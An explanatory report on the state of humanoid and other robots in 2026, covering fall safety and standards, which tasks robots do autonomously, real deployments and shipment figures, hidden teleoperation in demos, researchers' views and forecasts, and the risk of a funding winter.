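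A fall can do serious damage. A toppling 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 70 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from a second-floor window. A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.8 metres releases less than 240. This is one reason the company 1X made its home humanoid light and soft. Even so, 1X told the *Wall Street Journal* that families with young children couldn't take part in its test programme. Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures, away from people, and plans to let them out once they can slow down or stop whenever someone comes close.

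Gemini Robotics 2.5 can adjust a robot's movements to avoid hazards while it works. According to 智东西, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks near people by 43%. It reduces the risk of an arm hitting someone, but it doesn't help if the legs lose power.

A safer emergency stop would have the robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off. The motors, battery and cables all have to keep working for the second or two that takes. Agility's fault shows how this can go wrong, because crouching disconnected the leg.

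Safety engineers also work to a much stricter standard than a 99.8% success rate. Robot makers commonly design safety functions, such as emergency stops, to Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers therefore rely on simple, duplicated components whose failures they can analyse, and keep the safety function separate from the learned policy. This approach is much easier to apply to a stop button than to balance, which depends on nearly every motor in the legs.

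In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, but the standard was not written for machines that can fall over. That same year, an ISO working group began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. ISO standards commonly take about three years, so finishing this one before 2028 would be faster than usual. Until then, each manufacturer has to make its own case that a balancing robot is safe near workers, and the easiest way to do that is to fence the robot off. The planned standard covers only industrial robots, so it would not set how safe a humanoid has to be in a home with small children.

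## Where robots work on their own in 2026, and where people step in

A successful trial on a Mercedes-Benz production line doesn't show that robots do such work every day without help. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain tried to establish which jobs robots do routinely on their own, in an assessment for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They chose 14 tasks that matter economically, that use skills other jobs also need, and that robots had attempted often enough to judge. For each task they considered the robot that did it best, humanoid or not, and excluded machines that follow a script or are controlled remotely.

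They looked at reliability, speed, cost and the ability to handle new objects and places, then put each task at one of five stages:

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled surroundings.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task for real, but only in a few places or for limited purposes.
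5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but only one of the 11 handling tasks had. The last column of the table gives the stage that evidence from the rest of 2026 supports.

| Task | Stage in February | Best evidence at the time | Stage in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | Production | Amazon's Vulcan; Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes | Same |
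| Sorting packages on conveyor belts | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid worked for an hour at about 95% accuracy | Pilot at least |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence: 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Same |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | One robot loaded a dishwasher, another wiped counters | Same |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single skills, such as frying meat that people had cut up | Same, but less clearly |
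| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned one type of plank and a person did the screwing | Same |

The rating for packages was probably too low from the start. Rivière and Denain knew of no commercial use, but Ambi Robotics' customers were already using its package-sorting machines. Rivière and Denain may have left Ambi out because their version of the task includes turning packages so that a scanner can read the barcodes, and doing it well enough to replace the worker at the belt.

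Cooking got such a low rating mainly because no robot had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on skills it already had. Since then, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has learned to load an air fryer from a person's coaching, and Generalist's GEN-1.5 has learned short tasks from a single demonstration. These are steps toward that ability, but neither involved making a meal. The test requires a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the chopping.

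Kitchen cleaning may be the next task that robots do with less human help. Physical Intelligence's memory system, announced in March, lets a robot keep track of a job for more than ten minutes, which a full clean-up requires. But even the new Gemini Robotics model failed nearly half the time at sweeping up rubbish and more often than that at folding trousers, so neither kitchen cleaning nor laundry has become more autonomous yet. In furniture work, nobody seems to have met Benjie Holson's challenge to have a robot hammer in a nail.

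Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported a worse figure from Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, which found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Failure rates depend heavily on which tasks are tested and how much the robots have practised them. Physical Intelligence's robots failed 48% of the time on Holson's list, after hours of training on each task.

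### Controlled or forgiving surroundings

Rivière and Denain concluded that robots work on their own where people control the surroundings or where small errors do little harm. Vulcan, for example, works in an area without people, at storage shelves that Amazon designed. Nobody controls the sea 300 metres down, but an underwater inspection vehicle can be ten centimetres off course and still film the pipe.

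Cooking is hard for robots to do on their own because every kitchen is different and some mistakes, such as overcooking pasta, can't be undone. Robots do better at laundry than at most household tasks, partly because they can refold a shirt if they get it wrong.

Driving fits the rule less neatly, because a robotaxi's mistake can kill someone and its owner doesn't control the other drivers. Waymo succeeded partly by choosing where its cars drive and mapping those places in advance. If "controlled" surroundings include those chosen for being easier, the rule fits nearly every case. But it also becomes less useful for forecasting, because it is hard to know in advance how selective an operator will need to be.

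The reliability figures behind the ratings are also less certain than they look. The figure of over 99% for warehouse picking comes from interviews with roboticists. Rivière and Denain inferred a similar figure for underwater vehicles from customers' years of use. That use is reasonable evidence that the vehicles are worth paying for, but it doesn't show how many staff keep them running. The warehouse figure also can't include items a robot never attempts, such as the quarter or so of item types that Vulcan leaves to people.

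### What humanoids do for paying customers

Agility's Digit has one of the longest commercial records of any humanoid. It lifts plastic boxes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia. GXO tried Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

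In November 2025 Robotics and Automation News reported that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) gave the same figure eleven months later, so either nobody had updated the count or the robots had moved few more totes. Over the 17 months from the contract to the first report, 100,000 totes averages about 190 a day. At a guessed rate of one tote a minute, one robot could move that many in just over three hours.

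Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites Agility slides that list three robots at the site. It calls this the only deployment that a customer has confirmed, but it also reports that the parts maker Schaeffler has twice confirmed having three Digits in its American plants, where Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary has contracted for seven Digits and was installing three in the spring.

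Agility's finances also suggest that it has only a handful of robots working for customers. The company plans to rent out its next model for about $8,500 a month, according to a stock-market filing described in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Nexithon Technologies puts Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $174,362, with no robot sales. That would cover six months' rent on three or four robots at the planned rate. The filing also reports a total of 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, about what seven robots would log by running nonstop for a year.

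Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, has said that the company hasn't yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. GXO still plans to put Digits into two more warehouses in 2027. It has watched the robots for three years and wants more, which is better evidence than a video, even if GXO is partly counting on improvements in the next model.

AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, has published results from a more impressive single shift. At a tablet factory in Nanchang, its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). That result supports, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 99.87% on that job.

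A company release carried by the news agency AAP adds that the system had run for more than 140 hours, with less than 4% of the time lost to stoppages, which could still mean about 19 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The release gives a rate of up to 310 tablets an hour, or about one every 12 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 19 to 20 seconds per operation. The robot may handle two tablets at once, or the figures may describe different set-ups. AgiBot expected to have 100 of these robots on production lines by the third quarter.

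The other well-known makers have less to show, or have published less about it.

- UBTech delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Its customers are mostly carmakers and electronics manufacturers, but the delivery figure doesn't show how many of the robots work on production lines.
- Apptronik has the Mercedes-Benz trial and a letter of intent from GXO for up to 1,000 robots over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) notes that the plan depends on successful trials, and the first robots would arrive in late 2027.
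- Figure's best-documented factory work is the 1,250 hours that its previous model spent loading sheet metal at BMW.
- Tesla expects to start shipping Optimus in 2027, according to a December headline in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

### Who receives the robots

These small numbers are consistent with the larger shipment figures because most of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 didn't go to factories or warehouses. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in those six months, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

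| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Shows, research and the production of training data | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance, for example in shops | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

About 4,000 robots, or 18%, therefore went to industrial users, and some of those will have gone into trials or storage. The firm doesn't count rentals separately, but it says AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that hire out robots for performances. Those robots earn money, but they aren't evidence that a humanoid can do a worker's job, because a dance routine can be the same every night.

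Other analysts disagree about the shares. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reported that Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 robots in the same six months and put more than 70% of them in industrial and commercial use. Counterpoint's industrial and service shares add up to only 37%, so Smart Analytics Global probably counts as commercial some robots that Counterpoint assigns to shows. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand. By contrast, IDC (2026), another market research firm, put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

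Alex Zhou, the founder of the Chinese robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, with the low thousands working and most of the rest wanted for entertainment. He gave the estimate to Bloomberg, according to Nexithon Technologies. It is one person's guess, but it is close to what Counterpoint's shares imply.

Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the recent growth in humanoid robot shipments, according to Counterpoint figures cited in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments worldwide in the third quarter.

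AgiBot has proposed a better way to measure a robot fleet than counting shipments. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours each works autonomously, then by each robot's hourly output relative to a person's. Suppose a company has shipped 1,000 robots, but only 300 are active, and each of those works autonomously for five hours a day at half a person's hourly output. The active robots do 750 hours of human work a day, about as much as 94 people on eight-hour shifts. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, warns that the hours are the hardest part to measure accurately, because the time a robot is switched on often includes interventions, resets and pauses to cool down.

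### The people behind home robots

Tesla's event in October 2024 is the best-known case of hidden human help. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the Optimus robots walked by themselves, but staff elsewhere supervised many of their interactions with guests. When a guest asked one of the robots about this, the reply, presumably from its operator, was that a human was assisting it. The help was not entirely secret, but anyone who only watched the videos would have missed it.

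1X is more open about using human operators for its NEO humanoid, which costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that operators would control NEO at first because it couldn't yet work fully autonomously. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026), an article in a Russian technology magazine, still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

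Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* had tried a NEO robot a year earlier, with an operator controlling it for every chore. It took five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. Slow hands and a poor view limited the robot even with a person in control, so better software alone would not have made it quick.

1X has since given NEO new hands with a sense of touch, and in July it showed them screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, relays a *Wired* report that engineers had programmed some of the movements beforehand or controlled them live. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that even a robot with good hands needs reliable autonomy to do everyday chores.

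Like NEO, Loki Robotics' wheeled cleaning robots sometimes need human help. They have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but the company told Epoch AI's researchers or the public that many unusual cases required teleoperation.

The companies reply that remote help is temporary and useful because an operator gets the chore done, the robot records how, and the next version needs less help. This is a good argument in principle. If 1,000 owners each had an hour of remote help a day, 1X would collect 365,000 hours of robot data a year from 1,000 homes. Variety of places helped Physical Intelligence's models most, and human corrections made that company's later models more reliable.

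1X also has a strong financial reason to reduce how much help its robots get from operators. If an operator costs $20 an hour, an invented but plausible figure, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 25 hours of help a month, or 50 minutes a day, even if the robot itself costs nothing. But the company could also save money by hiring cheaper operators or limiting how much help each owner gets. Owners also have to accept a stranger seeing into their homes, which Mielnik notes has raised doubts about privacy.

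Almost no intervention rates have been published for humanoids in paid work, so it is hard to tell whether people are having to help them less. Nexithon Technologies found that nobody publishes the share of tasks that need a person, and the tracking site Humanoids Watch lists the same gap for Digit in *Agility Robotics*. Agility reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task", which presumably excludes time the robot spends waiting for someone to fix it. AgiBot promises "minimal human intervention" in its release but gives no number.

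The closest thing to a published rate of how often humanoids need human help comes from Tommoro Robotics' one-hour test, in which its robot needed help about 26 times. A single test by the robot's maker can't show a trend. Waymo's data is much better because California requires the company to report it. No regulator seems to require anything similar of humanoid makers, and a company whose robots need frequent help has little reason to publish the rate.

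### How to judge a demonstration

Until companies publish such rates, most people will judge robots by videos. A few questions help.

A video is better evidence of what a robot can do if it is uncut and its playback speed is known. A cut can hide a failure, or a person stepping in to untangle a shirt. Figure's hour-long video of package sorting is useful because viewers can count the mistakes and see that the robot was about four times slower than a worker. In Skild AI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case, the playback speed kept changing, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

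Judging a robot from a published success requires knowing how many attempts it made. If there was only one take, a success shows with 95% confidence only that the robot works at least one time in 20. A robot that works one time in 20 has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 takes, and the company can publish just the successful take.

What a robot demonstration shows depends partly on where it took place and who prepared the place. Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin, but it did this in a training warehouse. It also didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin or tie it first. Working in a stranger's kitchen would be a much harder test.

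A robot's success at a task can depend on how much it has practised that exact task. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which made Rivière and Denain suspect that it had trained on those particular locks. Both results have some value, but a viewer would be badly wrong to assume that the robots could do the same with any shoe or lock.

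Finally, it matters who or what was controlling the robot, which could be a learned policy, a fixed program, an operator, or a policy with an operator ready to take over. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) covered ten videos from humanoid makers in October and checked all but one, from 1X. Three, all from Figure, had a label stating that the robot was autonomous, one had a partial label, and five had none. None of the nine indicated when a person was steering. Unitree had labelled a post "Fully Autonomous" in September, but put no such label on the launch of its newest robot the following month.

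## Which obstacles researchers rank hardest, and whether another winter is likely

Surveys of researchers give surprisingly little help in deciding which obstacle is hardest, because most of them asked about something else.

The main American association of AI researchers surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Only 31%, roughly 150 people, chose to answer the questions on embodied AI, and they were presumably those most interested in the subject. Three-quarters of this group agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. When asked whether such research needs robots or can use simulated worlds, 52% called robotics useful, but only 20% called it essential. The remaining questions covered relevance to their own work, artificial evolution, and the value of psychology, neuroscience and philosophy, but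 not what holds robots back.

In the chapter accompanying the survey, AAAI's panel wrote that the main challenge is "coping with the realities of the world", which is too broad to single out any one obstacle. The panel also listed open questions without ranking them, such as whether simulators can become realistic enough for most training, and how to prove that a robot will stay within safety limits. It saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots with human-level abilities. Rodney Brooks, who sat on the panel, is pessimistic about dates, not about what is possible in principle.

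An older list shows how much the wording of the question matters. *10 Biggest Challenges in Robotics* (Crowe, 2018) describes a survey by the journal *Science Robotics*, from which experts picked ten challenges. The list included new materials, power, robot swarms, brain-computer interfaces and ethics, but manipulation had no heading of its own. The experts were choosing challenges that might see breakthroughs within five to ten years, which favours problems that seem close to being solved over the hardest ones.

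*A Roadmap for US Robotics*, published in 2009 by researchers from American universities and companies, treated human-like handling of objects as a critical capability and set targets for it at five, ten and fifteen years. It didn't show that handling was harder than the other capabilities it listed.

### What individuals put first

In Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), Theophile Gervet of Genesis AI calls manipulation the "core unsolved problem" and says that solving it would unlock more than 90% of the value of robotics. Physical Intelligence ranked generalization first, ahead of agility and dexterity, when it announced π0.5 in 2025. Brooks ranks touch first, and Yann LeCun ranks understanding of the physical world first.

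The first two differ mostly in emphasis. Pete Florence, the chief executive of Generalist, told Understanding AI that coping with a new background is basically "solved", at least for his company. He said it is still hard for a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip to do the same with one that has buckles. Gervet could call that a manipulation problem, since buckles are fiddly, and Physical Intelligence could call it a generalization problem, since the robot would manage if it had practised on buckles. Both companies would respond by training a large model on more varied data.

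Brooks instead thinks the cause is that these companies are collecting the wrong data. The Financial Times column *AI does not mean the robots are coming* (FT中文网) blames physics more broadly, including the limits of batteries. On this view, even a revolution in AI would leave the hardest problems unsolved.

### LeCun and world models

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models. According to *Media Monitor*, he said at Davos in January 2026 that no company building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He argues that the methods that worked for language don't work for robots.

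A world model is a program that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the robot's own movements. A VLA goes straight from a picture to a movement, whereas a robot with a world model tests many possible movements in the model, compares the predicted results with its goal, and carries out the best one. Shakey also planned with a model, but people wrote that model by hand. LeCun wants machines to learn the model, mostly by watching video. He points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and thinks this is possible because the teenager already knows how objects move.

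Meta's researchers, including LeCun, tested the idea in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a network to fill in hidden parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video. Predicting every missing pixel would waste most of the network's capacity on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree flutters. So an encoder turned the video into lists of numbers, and the network predicted the lists for the hidden parts. These lists could leave out the leaves and keep the position of the tree.

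The researchers then used 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network, which predicts how a movement of the arm changes the encoded view. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The software looks for the movements a₁, …, a_T that minimize

‖P(s, a₁, …, a_T) − g‖

where s is the encoded view from the camera, g is the encoded picture of the goal, and P is the predicted view after those movements.

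In a simplified example, suppose that the encoded view is just the position of a cup on a table. The cup is at 20 centimetres and should be at 30. The software compares pushes of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres, and the model predicts that the cup will end up at 24, 29 and 38. The 10-centimetre push has the smallest predicted error, so the robot makes it. If the cup stops at 27 because the table was stickier than the model predicted, the robot plans again from there.

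In two laboratories not in the training data, the robot moved a cup to the requested place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. It did this with only 62 hours of robot data. But it took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and people gave it pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the final one.

A world model's errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. If each predicted step is off by half a centimetre in the same direction, a prediction 20 steps ahead is off by 10 centimetres, and cooking dinner takes far more than 20 steps. A model trained on video also lacks data on touch. LeCun and Brooks agree that the humanoid companies are on the wrong track, but LeCun's remedy depends on the kind of data Brooks considers inadequate. AAAI's panel was closer to Brooks, writing that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video. The 62 hours of robot data partly answer that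 objection, since they record what happens when a robot moves.

LeCun's approach and the companies' have already begun to overlap. The image generator that guides Physical Intelligence's π0.7 does part of a world model's job, because its pictures are predictions. LeCun and the companies still disagree about whether such predictions can supplement a VLA or have to replace it. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of program on the same recordings and giving them the same unfamiliar tasks.

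### How earlier forecasts fared

The 2009 roadmap predicted that within 15 years, robot hands with touch sensors almost as dense as those in human hands would handle the objects that factory workers handle. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of reaching various milestones. The milestones included a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee, and a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres.

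| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands with dense touch sensors in factories (roadmap) | 2009 | 2024 | Not in ordinary use |
| Even chance of folding laundry like a shop employee (median researcher) | 2016 | About 2022 | Still slower and less reliable |
| Even chance of beating the best runners over 5 km (median researcher) | 2016 | About 2028 | Already faster than people over 100 metres |
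| About 10,000 Optimus robots built (Elon Musk) | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | Little or no useful work by January 2026 |
| Humanoids with human-level ability (Jensen Huang of Nvidia) | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Far off |

Forecasters were too optimistic about hands and roughly right, or even too cautious, about legs.

Accounts differ on what Musk conceded about Tesla's Optimus robots in January 2026. The Chinese commentary *人形机器人，进入淘汰赛* (Xu, 2026) reports that none were doing useful work in Tesla's factories, while *Media Monitor* reports that some were doing simple tasks. Either way, the robots weren't close to the workforce he had described a year earlier.

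Brooks has kept the most thorough public record of predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that his 2018 predictions had held up well but were, overall, a little too optimistic. In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he marked two of the robot predictions correct 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or one that carries a parcel from a van to just inside the front door. He hadn't seen a convincing demonstration of either.

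The score somewhat overstates his accuracy, because most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given date, and a robot that arrives late can't prove them wrong. His errors are more informative, because they run in both directions. He was too pessimistic about driverless taxis in San Francisco, and he now thinks that his date of 2031 for a major city banning human drivers from a large area is "in grave danger".

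Brooks predicted that there would be no lab demonstration before 2026 of a robot that can get around almost any American home, and in July he wrote that none existed. He dismissed the homes in company videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways. In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes from which it had collected no data. DoNews's *别等了，人形机器人拿不到“大结果”了？* (2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of their tasks, which were tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. The robots had trained on these chores elsewhere, and success at them doesn't show that a robot can cope with a home's stairs and clutter. Still, the test is a much better response to Brooks than another video would be.

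The forecasts for the next decade are far apart.

- In 2025 the design firm StudioRed surveyed over 200 robot product developers and industrial designers, and 53.7% thought robots would adapt to new tasks and places without constant human control within five years, according to Robotics and Automation News.
- Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in August 2026 that robots might manage about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, from spoken or written instructions alone, in two to three years if things go well. His conservative estimate was five to ten years.
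- Jonathan Hurst of Agility expects robots to need ten years before they do useful work in homes.
- Brooks expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

Some of these forecasts could come true together. A robot that manages 80% of tasks could satisfy Wang's definition, but Hurst's customers could still find it useless because it fails at one in five. Brooks also allows that dexterity may improve a lot and still be poor by human standards. The StudioRed respondents' forecast is the least informative of the four, since many of them design products and don't research robot learning.

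### Four time scales

Forecasts of robot numbers have a different problem from forecasts of ability. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people mix up four processes that run at different speeds.

A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Going from a well-engineered product to mass use typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware, because someone has to build factories, supply chains and customer support. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use. Hype can grow within months, and a person who sees new laboratory results every six months may wrongly expect deployment to move at the same pace.

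When a reader suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, Brooks answered that everyone in his examples had thought their own time was different. His answer isn't conclusive, because he chose the examples. More than half of American adults had a smartphone within about six years of the first iPhone's release in 2007. But smartphones had advantages that household robots lack, since they improved on a product people already had and phone networks were ready for them.

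His own account of the Falcon 9 rocket gives a useful yardstick. Brooks was surprised that its total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very high for any complex technology. Companies will have shipped perhaps 75,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. If that total grew by 38% a year until 2050, it would reach

75,000 × 1.38²⁴ ≈ 170 million

Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050. To reach that, the number of humanoids would have to grow about 49% a year for 24 years, even if none ever wore out.

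Nearer-term forecasts vary just as much. Brooks cites an unnamed chief executive of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households (about 13 million homes) by 2030. The market researcher IDC expects worldwide shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, with growth of about 95% a year, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). At that growth rate, shipments from 2026 to 2030 would total only about a million robots worldwide.

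IDC's forecast may be too low for now. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, more than IDC's growth rate implies for the full year. Factories are making humanoids faster than expected, while the robots are becoming useful more slowly than their makers promised. This should worry investors, because the makers need customers to keep buying the robots.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

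Investment in robotics companies reached a record $40.7 billion in 2025, or 9% of all venture funding, according to *5 Hard Truths About Robotics and AI*. Xu reports an estimate from the broker Haitong International that Chinese embodied AI companies raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in the first half of 2026. Haitong expects about 150 billion yuan for the full year, which would mean the second half brings in only half as much as the first. Even this optimistic report therefore forecasts a slowdown, though six months of lower funding would fall far short of a winter.

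Figure's investors value the company at $39 billion. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), Brooks complained that some startups were valued in the billions before they had shipped a product.

Unitree is a better test case because it sells thousands of robots, earns a profit and publishes accounts. It listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026 at an issue price of 150.80 yuan a share, 219 times its earnings per share. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*, report that it raised about 6.1 billion yuan and ended the day worth 341.8 billion ($50.7 billion). At the opening price it was briefly worth 444.9 billion. By 29 October its value had fallen to 267.9 billion yuan, according to JRJ's *财报“不好看”，宇树科技股价下跌！* (2026). That is 40% below the peak but still more than four times its value at the issue price.

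Unitree's accounts contain reasons for both enthusiasm and doubt. Revenue rose 56% to 1.82 billion yuan ($273 million) in the first nine months of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026*). In the third quarter, revenue grew 70% but profit fell 17%, a drop that Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) attributes to higher research spending on embodied AI.

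At its October price, Unitree was worth about 114 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. If investors eventually value the company at ten times revenue, which is still generous for a manufacturer, revenue would have to grow more than elevenfold to justify the October price. At 56% growth a year, that would take five and a half years, and shareholders would have gained nothing in the meantime. The price makes sense only if Unitree's market becomes much larger than today's, which probably requires robots that do ordinary work.

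Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots are currently used mainly for shows and research, and haven't yet entered production work on a large scale. According to Xu, over 90% of the company's humanoid revenue in 2025 came from research institutes, universities and technology companies, which use the robots to develop better ones. This revenue is real, but many of the orders depend on the same enthusiasm that supports the share price.

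Other companies have already failed or struggled. The American startup K-Scale Labs closed in November 2025, and Cartwheel Robotics followed in February 2026 after it couldn't raise money. UBTech's revenue grew 53% in 2025, but the company lost 790 million yuan, and its shares were trading below their 2023 issue price in late August 2026. Companies with useful products can fail too. iRobot had sold tens of millions of cleaning robots, but it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after years of losing ground to cheaper rivals.

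### The comparison with past winters

AAAI's panel attributes the past winters to "over-promising", but it also mattered who was paying.

| | 1970s | Late 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Machines that do any human work within a generation | Programs that replace specialists; vehicles that scout for the army | Humanoids that do general work in factories and homes within years |
| Technical limit | Searches that grew explosively; programs that worked only in tiny worlds | Rules that were costly to maintain; vision that failed in shadows | Unreliable handling, especially of anything new |
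| Trigger for cuts | The Lighthill report in Britain; new priorities at ARPA | Cheap workstations; a test vehicle without a customer | None so far |
| Funders | Mainly one public body in each country | DARPA, plus companies buying expert systems | Venture funds, technology companies, carmakers, governments, public shareholders |
| What survived | Planning methods; factory robots | Road-following research; European self-driving cars | Probably robotaxis, warehouse robots and factory arms |

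The 2026 column differs most in who provides the funding, so no single report or agency could do as much damage as in the earlier winters.

But having many funders helps only if they decide independently. Venture funds watch one another, and a fall in Unitree's shares affects what investors will pay for every other humanoid company. The large technology companies that fund robotics are also spending heavily on language models, and a slump in the language model business could make them cut both. Government support could weaken too. On 28 August 2026, Li Chao of China's main planning agency warned local authorities against blindly rushing into robotics.

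#### Why money could leave

The deadlines for several promises are close, and some investors have paid prices that leave little room for delay. If Brooks is right that deployment takes decades, even a robot that works perfectly in 2028 won't earn enough by 2030 to justify those prices. He expects most of the early humanoid companies to "quietly shut up shop" and the survivors to redefine what they are doing.

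Changing fashions in robotics add to the risk of another winter. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, said in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that the exhibition floors of big robotics conferences were once all drones, then all robot dogs, and are now all hands and humanoids. Something else may replace humanoids. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin, who works on humanoids himself, said in the same discussion that they are rarely the best solution for a job today. A wheeled robot is much easier to control when the task is just to pick something up and put it elsewhere.

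Some of the companies' own leaders are trying to lower expectations. At an industry event in late 2025, Kaan Dogrusoz, the chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared humanoids to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that was the right idea long before the technology was ready. The comparison gives investors reason for both hope and caution, because Apple did eventually sell hand-held computers widely, but only with a different product.

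#### Why the research would probably go on

Robots' results are still improving, whereas many expert systems had stopped improving by the time their customers gave up on them. Biswas described a sudden improvement over the past couple of years at RoboCup, an international robot football competition. The humanoids fall over less, and teams can let them play without people following them around. In 2026 the competition had 55 humanoid teams and staged a demonstration match with eleven robots on each side. Football doesn't involve hands, so these gains are little evidence of progress in household work, but robots use the same learned controllers to move around factories.

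Robotics also has a large business that doesn't depend on humanoids. Factories worldwide installed more than 500,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most of these don't need a robot foundation model. Waymo and Amazon have working services to improve. A humanoid bust would hurt their suppliers and perhaps their share prices, but both companies would still have reason to invest in robots.

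Robotics also benefits from progress elsewhere in AI, since VLAs are built on vision-language models. But the success of language models can draw money and people away from robotics, as it did when OpenAI dropped robotics in 2020, so jobs in the field are less protected than the technology.

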